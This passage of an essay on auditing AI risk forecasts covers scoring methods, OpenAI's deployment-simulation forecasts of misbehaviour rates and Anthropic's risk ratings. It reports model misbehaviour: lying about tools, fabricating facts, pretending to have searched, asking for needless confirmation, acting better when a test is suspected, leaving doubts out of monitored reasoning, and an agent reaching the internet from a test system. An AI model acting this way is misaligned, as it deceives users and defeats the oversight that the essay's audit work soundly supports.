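The log ratio is the number of doublings between forecast and outcome. It is +1 if the outcome was double the forecast and −1 if it was half. The mean log ratio over many forecasts is zero when overestimates and underestimates balance, so it avoids the problem Simpson found with averaging plain ratios of regulatory costs.

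The table applies these measures to four invented forecasts, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Outcome | Multiplicative error | Log ratio | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10 | 8 | 16 | 2 | +1 | Wrong |
| Invented facts | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2 | +1 | Right |
| Flattery | 50 | 40 | 20 | 2 | −1 | Right |
| Unsafe medical advice | 5 | 6 | 24 | 4 | +2 | Right |

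The mean log ratio is 0.75, so the outcomes were typically about 1.7 times the forecasts (2 to the power 0.75). If the auditor ignores the signs, the mean is 1.25 doublings, so the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.4. The forecaster got three of the four directions right, but someone tossing a coin would get two right on average. The direction is also nearly meaningless when the rate has barely changed.

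Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, warns that choosing forecasting methods by their average percentage error systematically favours those that forecast too low. Suppose a harm is equally likely to occur 50 or 200 times. A forecast of 100 has an expected error of 75%, because it will be either 100% too high or 50% too low. A forecast of 50 has an expected error of 37.5%. A company scored this way would do best to publish the most optimistic figure. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, written for scientists who model the Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median log ratio as a measure of bias. Using the median also keeps one very large error from dominating the result.

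If the monitor finds no cases, the forecast can't be divided by the observed rate, which is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore estimate the rate from K cases in N turns as (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). No cases in 100,000 turns then gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000, and a forecast of 2 per 100,000 is too high by a factor of about 4.

### How wrong a perfect forecast can look

The outcome is usually an estimate too, because the auditor sees only a sample of the turns. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. If this is exactly right, the number of violations in a random sample of 100,000 turns follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events. The number will be between 3 and 15 about 98% of the time. An auditor who found 3 would record a multiplicative error of 2.9 for a perfect forecast.

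Suppose the true rate is double the forecast, at 17.2 violations per 100,000 turns. An auditor who raises the alarm at 15 or more violations will detect the doubling about 73% of the time, and will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the forecast is right. With 150,000 turns and a threshold of 20 violations, the auditor will detect the doubling about 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time. The forecast implies about 13 violations in this larger sample. Rarer behaviours need proportionally more turns to reach that number, so a forecast of one violation per million turns needs a sample of about 13 million turns.

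These figures assume that the forecast has no sampling error. If the forecast came from a simulation, and the auditor wants to know whether the simulated and real rates differ, each sample needs nearly 300,000 turns. The samples must be larger if many turns come from the same conversations, because one user who repeatedly provokes violations can produce a cluster of them.

An auditor who checks many categories will also find some apparent changes by chance. OpenAI tested each category of forbidden content for a difference between Sol and GPT-5.5, accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm each time, and did not correct for the number of tests. With ten independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 65%. In the same card, OpenAI shades the range in which about 90% of errors would fall if chance were the only cause. Adding such a range to any table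 of scores is useful, provided readers expect about one in ten perfect forecasts to fall outside it.

### Probabilities

A forecast such as "there is a 10% chance of a serious break-in this year" needs a different score, because the event either happens or doesn't. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the two usual formulas. If q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

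Brier score = (y − q)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Some authors reverse the signs so that higher is better, so auditors should state which convention they follow. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform GJOpen uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

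| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating what it believes. Suppose a company believes the probability is p but publishes q. Its expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when q equals p. The absolute error, the gap between y and q, is not proper. A company that believes the chance of an accident is 10% expects an absolute error of 0.18 if it publishes 10%, but only 0.10 if it publishes zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,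 and Estimation*, call propriety essential in evaluating forecasts.

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters for rare events. If a disaster happens, a company that gave it a 0.1% chance gets almost the same Brier score as one that gave it 1%. The logarithmic score gives the first company a clearly worse score, and its penalty is infinite for a company that called the disaster impossible.

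Williams and colleagues also use a logarithmic score for rates, treating every sampled turn as a yes-or-no event. This score suits statistical tests, but common behaviours dominate the average. The penalty for missing a rise from 100 to 200 per 100,000 is ten times the penalty for missing a rise from 10 to 20. If the rarer behaviour is the more dangerous one, the auditor should show each category's score separately.

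An auditor with many probability forecasts can check their calibration by grouping them by the probability given. About a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should happen. But twenty well-calibrated 10% forecasts could easily produce anywhere from zero to four events, so a single system card will rarely contain enough forecasts for this check.

### Bias across many forecasts

The log ratios from many forecasts can show whether a company tends to err in one direction. If the company is unbiased and its errors are symmetrical, each log ratio could just as easily have had the opposite sign. In a sign-flip test, the auditor tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as high as the real one. The four invented forecasts have 16 combinations, and four of them give a mean of 0.75 or more, so a mean this high would come up 25% of the time without any bias. If all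 four forecasts had been too low, the figure would still have been one in 16, but with ten forecasts it could be as low as one in 1,024. Williams and colleagues use this test to compare their forecasts with simpler ones. Like the earlier count of misses in one direction, it assumes independent errors.

The auditor must not choose which forecasts to test by looking at which behaviours turned out worst. Suppose a card correctly forecasts 5 violations per 100,000 turns for each of 100 behaviours. In a sample of 100,000 turns, about three of the behaviours will show 10 or more violations by chance, and an auditor who looked only at those three would conclude that the company had underestimated the harm by half. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of grocery items that sold no units on a given day. Every forecast for those items was too high, because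 average sales can't be negative. He proposes grouping forecasts by predicted value, then comparing each group's average outcome with the prediction.

Scoring forecasts only when a disaster happened also encourages exaggeration. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters. The first made the best possible forecast each time, and the second always added 2.5 to it. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the second did better, with an average error of 1.16 against the first's 1.35. Scoring only the extreme cases is still common. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points to recent comparisons of weather models that use only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred.

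This kind of selection can harm people. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter because they had not warned the public, though a higher court later acquitted them. Auditors of AI forecasts will be tempted to open a system card only after an incident, and if they do, they will miss both the false alarms and the correct forecasts that nothing would happen.

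### Baselines and severity weights

A forecast's score is hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with. For the four invented behaviours, a baseline forecast of no change from the previous model has a typical error of about 3.0, compared with 2.4 for the company's forecasts, though the baseline did better on harassment.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a standard way to express the comparison, the skill score. When a perfect forecast would score zero, it is

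skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

In the invented example, the average errors are 1.25 doublings for the company and 1.57 for the baseline, so the skill is about 0.2. This means the company's average error was about a fifth smaller than the baseline's. A negative skill would mean that readers would have done better to ignore the card and assume no change. However, skill scores are generally not proper, which means a forecaster can sometimes improve its expected skill by reporting something other than its true belief. For the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so an audit of a few forecasts should publish the plain scores too.

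Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the "same as last time" rule, which proved hard to beat. They also reported separately on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The rule is necessarily wrong by at least that factor for each of them, so beating it there is easier than it looks. Selecting behaviours with a large *predicted* change would be fairer.

Comparing developers is harder still, because their scores are directly comparable only if they forecast the same things. A developer that forecasts only stable, well-understood behaviours will have small errors. An auditor could ask every developer to forecast the same list of behaviours.

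Any overall score also needs weights, since an error about weapons matters more than an error about flattery. The auditor has to fix these weights before seeing the outcomes, because someone who picks them afterwards can make the same company look far too optimistic or somewhat too pessimistic. In the invented example, the outcomes average about 3.1 times the forecasts if unsafe medical advice gets ten times the weight of each other behaviour, but about 0.7 times if flattery gets that weight instead.

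An audit should weight categories of harm rather than individual outcomes, because giving extra weight to whatever turned out badly would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Even a well-weighted total loses some information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. It notes that multiplying probability by consequence loses part of that information, since a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can have the same product. An audit should therefore publish scores for each level of severity alongside the total.

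### Why hundreds of quiet years are needed

None of these scores works well for catastrophes. A company that puts the probability of a catastrophe at zero gets a perfect score every year until one happens. The auditor can still ask how high the true probability could be, given that none has happened yet.

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no catastrophe in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

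(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who report no complications, as long as n is over 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but a rate just below that would still be high if the complication is death.

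If each trial is one model in use for one year, it would take about 300 model-years without a catastrophe to support a claim that the risk is under 1% a year. The three GPT-5.6 models provide three model-years a year, so this would take a century, and supporting a claim of under 0.1% would take a thousand years.

Counting conversations instead of years gives no stronger evidence that catastrophes are rare. A billion harmless conversations give an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion conversations, which is still three a year if people have a billion conversations with the model every year. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but this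 helps only if the sampled conversations can trigger the failure.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find no events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If investigators would trace a catastrophe to the model only three times in ten, the required 300 model-years become 1,000. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

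The biggest problem is that the rule described in O'Reilly's *Case Summary* requires independent trials with a constant probability, and model-years meet neither condition. OpenAI released Sol, Terra and Luna as one family with related safeguards, so a trick that defeats one may well defeat the others. If the three always failed together, 300 model-years would amount to only 100 trials, and the upper bound would be 3%. The probability also varies as models become more capable, developers change the safeguards and attackers learn, so a year without incidents for a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one.

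People can also easily mistake an upper bound for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials and were discovered only after approval, which can make these effects look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that bounds also become too pessimistic when combined.

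The Bayesian alternative is to start with a probability based on other knowledge and update it with the record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, favour this approach because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI, though, the starting probability would almost entirely determine the estimate. After three model-years without an event, two standard ways of expressing complete ignorance give estimates of 20% and 12.5% a year, and anyone who wants a lower figure has to argue for it. The auditor should state how much of the final figure comes from that argument and how much from the record.

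### Pooled records, precursors and premises

Pooling data across developers would provide more model-years. Ten companies with three models each would reach 300 in a decade. Nuclear power shows that pooling can work, at least once accidents have happened. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) compared the accident rates predicted by the industry's risk models with the actual record. He could reject those predictions with very high confidence, even when he allowed safety standards to vary over time and between regions.

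Accidents can refute a low forecast much faster than their absence can confirm it. If the true risk were one in 1,000 a year, the chance of two catastrophes in 100 independent model-years would be about one in 200. A pooled record with no catastrophes is far less informative, and it can hide a careless developer. If 30 of the 300 catastrophe-free model-years belonged to a developer whose models carry a 5% yearly risk, that developer would still have had a 21% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Developers also share attackers, methods and contractors, so pooled model-years are not fully independent.

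Precursors, the smaller events that could have led to a catastrophe, are more common than catastrophes. Congress requires the NRC to run a programme that examines events and faults at American reactors every year and ranks them. Its analysts can estimate how likely a given event was to lead to reactor core damage. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses precursors to estimate how often cores are damaged, complementing estimates from engineering models.

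An AI auditor could do the same with break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face. If there were ten precursors in 50 model-years, and each had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated risk would be 10 × 0.01 ÷ 50, or 0.2% a year. But the 1% is a forecast that nobody can check directly. If it should have been 10%, the risk is 2% a year. Reactor engineers know the main ways a broken pump can lead to a melted core, but there is no agreed account of how a misbehaving agent could lead to a catastrophe.

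A fall in the number of precursors can also be misleading. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reports on a study by researchers at Sussex and ETH Zurich of more than 200 nuclear accidents. Accidents had become much less frequent, but the researchers still thought it more likely than not that accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima would happen once or twice a century. An AI developer could also reduce its count by looking less hard for precursors.

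The auditor can instead check the premises of the developer's argument. A low risk rating may depend on claims that filters stop most dangerous requests, that monitors catch most misbehaviour and that test systems keep agents off the internet. The auditor can test such claims with a few hundred trials and use the scores for rates and probabilities. This seems the most useful substitute because it also shows the developer what to repair. The premise that test systems keep agents off the internet failed in July 2026, months before anyone could have judged OpenAI's broader claims about severe harm.

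True premises don't guarantee a true conclusion. Suppose an attacker has to get past four barriers, and tests confirm that each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together in about one attempt in 10,000. If the skills that defeat one barrier also defeat the others, all four could fail together in close to one attempt in ten, and testing the barriers separately wouldn't reveal this. The auditor has to test them together, with attackers who can choose when to attack. The developer may also have left out a premise, such as that there is no way around all four barriers.

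A good record on smaller questions might still be a reason to trust a forecaster about catastrophes. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to find out whether accuracy on the two is linked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The institute's fuller report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) did about equally well overall on those 38. Near-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's forecasts of catastrophe to the other's.

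## A numerical case: OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates

In spring 2026 OpenAI forecast how often its new model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with records of real use. About half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome, and one was wrong by a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

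### How deployment simulation works

Most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected to provoke misbehaviour. They show what a model does under pressure, but not how often ordinary users will run into the problem. Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
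2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count the replies it flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a city's rainfall and then complained that the figure looked wrong. GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange and answers the complaint in GPT-5.2's place. The user never sees this answer, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

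The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

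### The GPT-5.4 test

Eleven of the 20 categories were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. To measure outcomes, the team sampled about 700,000 conversations from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release.

The team registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the forecasts would beat the "same as last time" baseline. The second was that they would beat estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's older test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

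OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March, which Williams and colleagues say was before the release. However, the outcome window opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it looked at the outcomes. The categories, outcome window, hypotheses and scoring rule stayed the same.

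The forecasts that OpenAI reports were therefore blind, but some were made after the release. By 20 April the conversations used to check them had been in OpenAI's logs for more than three weeks, and outsiders have to trust that nobody on the team had looked. I see no reason to doubt it, since some of the revised forecasts were still badly wrong. But only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release, and they did not clearly beat either baseline. By chance alone, a result at least as good would occur 64% of the time against "same as last time" and 13% of the time against the older test set. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

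### Directions and correlations

The simulations were good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the older test set did so in seven (54%). For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, the simulations were right in all four cases and the older test set in two.

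The whole gap comes from five cases that the simulations got right and the older test set got wrong, all involving extremism or help with violent wrongdoing. Every model had a perfect score on the older extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change three times, and OpenAI counted each tie as a miss. This is fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But without extremism the gap is much smaller: the simulations got nine out of ten right, and the older test set got seven out of ten.

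Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content about 24 times as often as extremist content, and anyone with GPT-5.2's figures would have expected a large gap. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, compared with about 0.87 between GPT-5.2's rates and the outcome.

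The third hypothesis held up, since the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Its threshold was based on the sample size. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations should appear about 20 times in 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is one earlier behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but OpenAI ran that simulation only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

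### The contest with "same as last time"

The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
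| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Same as last time |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Same as last time |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Same as last time |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. Someone who relied on GPT-5.2's record would have greatly underestimated it.

Overall, though, the simulation did not forecast better than the baseline. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a result at least this good would occur by chance 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Both had a median multiplicative error of about 1.5.

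The registered test used a logarithmic score, in which common behaviours carry the most weight. The simulation's deficit on fabricated facts was larger than its overall deficit, so it would have scored better than the baseline without that category. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for this category, registering 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look far worse than it was. Before the correction, the average score favoured the simulation, though not significantly. Williams and colleagues disclose the mistake and use the corrected result, even though it weakens their case. An outsider with only the registered figures could not have found the mistake.

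The simulation did better than the older test set in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

OpenAI argues that the forecasts matter most for behaviours whose rates change a lot. The simulation was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. But nobody knows on release day which rates will change, so it is fairer to test the forecasts that predicted large changes. By the published rates, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of them were closer to the outcome than the old rate was. A large predicted change was therefore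 worth investigating, but it didn't justify preferring the forecast to the old rate.

The worst miss was for calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. Using the browser as a calculator poses little danger in itself. But if the behaviour had been leaking users' data, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would have reassured the people deciding on the release, even though the true rate was 21 times higher.

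The large errors also all made the model look better behaved than it turned out to be. Nine outcomes were more than 1.5 times the forecast, while no forecast was too high by that much, although the one for self-harm came close. If the nine errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, all nine would be underestimates about once in 500 times. But they all came from one simulation, and the simplest explanation is a shared technical fault.

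### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own users' conversations. A perfectly realistic simulation would reproduce GPT-5.4's real rates, so any difference from those rates shows a fault in the simulated environment. They then compared this run with the original forecast, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both used the same model and environment, so the difference between them measures the effect of people bringing different conversations to a new model.

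The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve real users. OpenAI has since fixed this. The finding is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out, as in EPA's estimate for the acid rain programme, so repairing one could make some forecasts worse.

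Some of the errors were about the same size in each release. The rate of harassment, for example, was between 1.7 and 1.9 times the forecast in all three releases. A forecaster can remove such an error by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, since both will be too low by about the same factor. This may be why the simulations were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself.

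Real rates also change while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. The model may not have been entirely constant, because OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions during a release. Still, the date of the conversations matters, and Williams and colleagues now think it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

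Simulation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may use them hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model use them on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. A third model then tried to tell the real ending of a task from the simulated one. When the second model had access to these resources, the third mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

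### Whose conversations, and whose graders

The test uses only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on the model. The comparison is still fair because OpenAI left out the same kinds of conversations from both the forecast and the outcome. But it doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in the excluded uses, and someone who wants help with a crime has an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat.

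The forecast and the measured rate also depend on the same graders, which are copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5. If a grader misses half of all harassment in both simulated and real conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but outsiders can't run them on the private conversations.

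Fixed grader instructions don't guarantee a constant measurement either. For the deception categories, the grader reads the model's private reasoning. For example, it flags a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would get a better score without becoming more honest. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

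### The forecasts in later system cards

The next forecasts appeared two days after the team first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. It also suspected that its software for removing personal details caused the grader to wrongly flag some replies as fabricated.

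In the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for Sol, 85% below the figure in the earlier card. Most of that difference must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because it expected Sol to produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 and did not include harassment among the significant changes it predicted.

The July card did not show how the GPT-5.5 forecasts turned out, though it should have. OpenAI wrote that its simulation pipeline had changed so much that GPT-5.5's real rates could not be compared with the April estimates, "making it infeasible to fairly validate them". It promised to prioritise such checks in future cards.

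This explanation is incomplete, because a better simulator doesn't prevent anyone from checking the old one's forecasts. The check only requires applying the April graders and the April rules for choosing conversations to GPT-5.5's real use. Presumably the graders or the rules also changed, and OpenAI either didn't keep the old version or decided not to run it. Freezing the measurements, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.4 study, is meant to prevent this problem.

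The July card does include a check of the simulator. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own past conversations and compared the simulated misbehaviour rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. This suggests that the environment had become much more realistic. But the check doesn't test a forecast, because the conversations came from a model that was already in use.

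The GPT-6 Astra card came out eight weeks later. Its chapters on model safety and alignment do not report how the GPT-5.6 forecasts turned out, though OpenAI may have checked them internally or in a later document. The card also has no new forecast of forbidden content in chats, for which it reports only tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

The card does forecast misbehaviour when OpenAI's own staff use Codex. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour (grade 3 or higher), and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is too large to be due to chance. A later appendix makes a similar comparison between the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which had 42 flags, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 66.

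The Astra forecast is less certain than the counts suggest, partly because the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, which has become less informative. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original ones, so it may have behaved better than it would in real work. When OpenAI set aside every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but this can't rule out suspicions that the model didn't write down.

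OpenAI could check this forecast because it monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools. It would have to compare Astra with Sol on similar tasks, since staff may give the stronger model harder work.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected them by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would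 do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. Outsiders would do somewhat worse, because they usually can't see the model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for deception and similar categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

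With an average error of 2.44, WildChat is too imprecise to reveal small mistakes in a forecast. If a company forecasts 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and an outsider's replay gives an estimate of 25, the company may still be right. An estimate of 200 would be a good reason to question the forecast. A replay can also miss rare behaviours because of its sample size. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

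WildChat is least useful where models act for their users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For six categories linked to tool use, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. The average error in the three-model study was far smaller, so a few extreme misses may account for much of this figure. WildChat is weak here because so many of its conversations are short. About two-thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

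Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. They also can't tell whether both methods measure serious misalignment or just general quality.

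Nobody has shown that WildChat predicts real misbehaviour rates for any company but OpenAI. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may work better for OpenAI's models than for others. To find out, Anthropic or Google would have to compare the rates from a WildChat replay with those in its own private records, as OpenAI did. Either company could publish the rates without releasing any conversations.

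## A verbal case: Anthropic's "very low" and "low" risk ratings

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models in words such as "very low", so an auditor can't divide the forecast by the rate observed later, as with OpenAI's forecast rates. In August 2026, Anthropic used "low" in several places where it had written "very low" in February. It raised its rating for misaligned models because it had become less sure of its arguments. For biological weapons, it decided that the February rating had been too favourable, because about 50,000 contractors had been using its models with the safety filters off.

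### Four reports in ten months

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which considered whether the company's models, acting on their own, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) drew largely on evidence up to 20 August and came out ten weeks later.

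Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February 2026, with almost the same rating. The policy at the time didn't require the report, because the company had concluded that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic wrote it anyway because ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

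Later that month, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the ratings to four kinds of catastrophe and to the company as a whole. The August edition came out on the 14th and covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. These include "Model 2", which the company doesn't plan to release and which is somewhat more capable than the released Claude Mythos 5.

| Report | Sabotage or misalignment | Automated research | Chemical and biological weapons |
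|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Not rated | Not rated |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Not rated | Not rated |
| Company-wide, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Known kinds: very low but not negligible. Novel kinds: low, but with substantial uncertainty |
| Company-wide, August 2026 | Low | Low | Low but not negligible |

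The August entries for research and weapons follow a summary by the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The two February ratings for sabotage amount to one forecast. The company-wide report repeats the argument of the Opus 4.6 report, much of it word for word, so an auditor who counted both ratings would score the same forecast twice.

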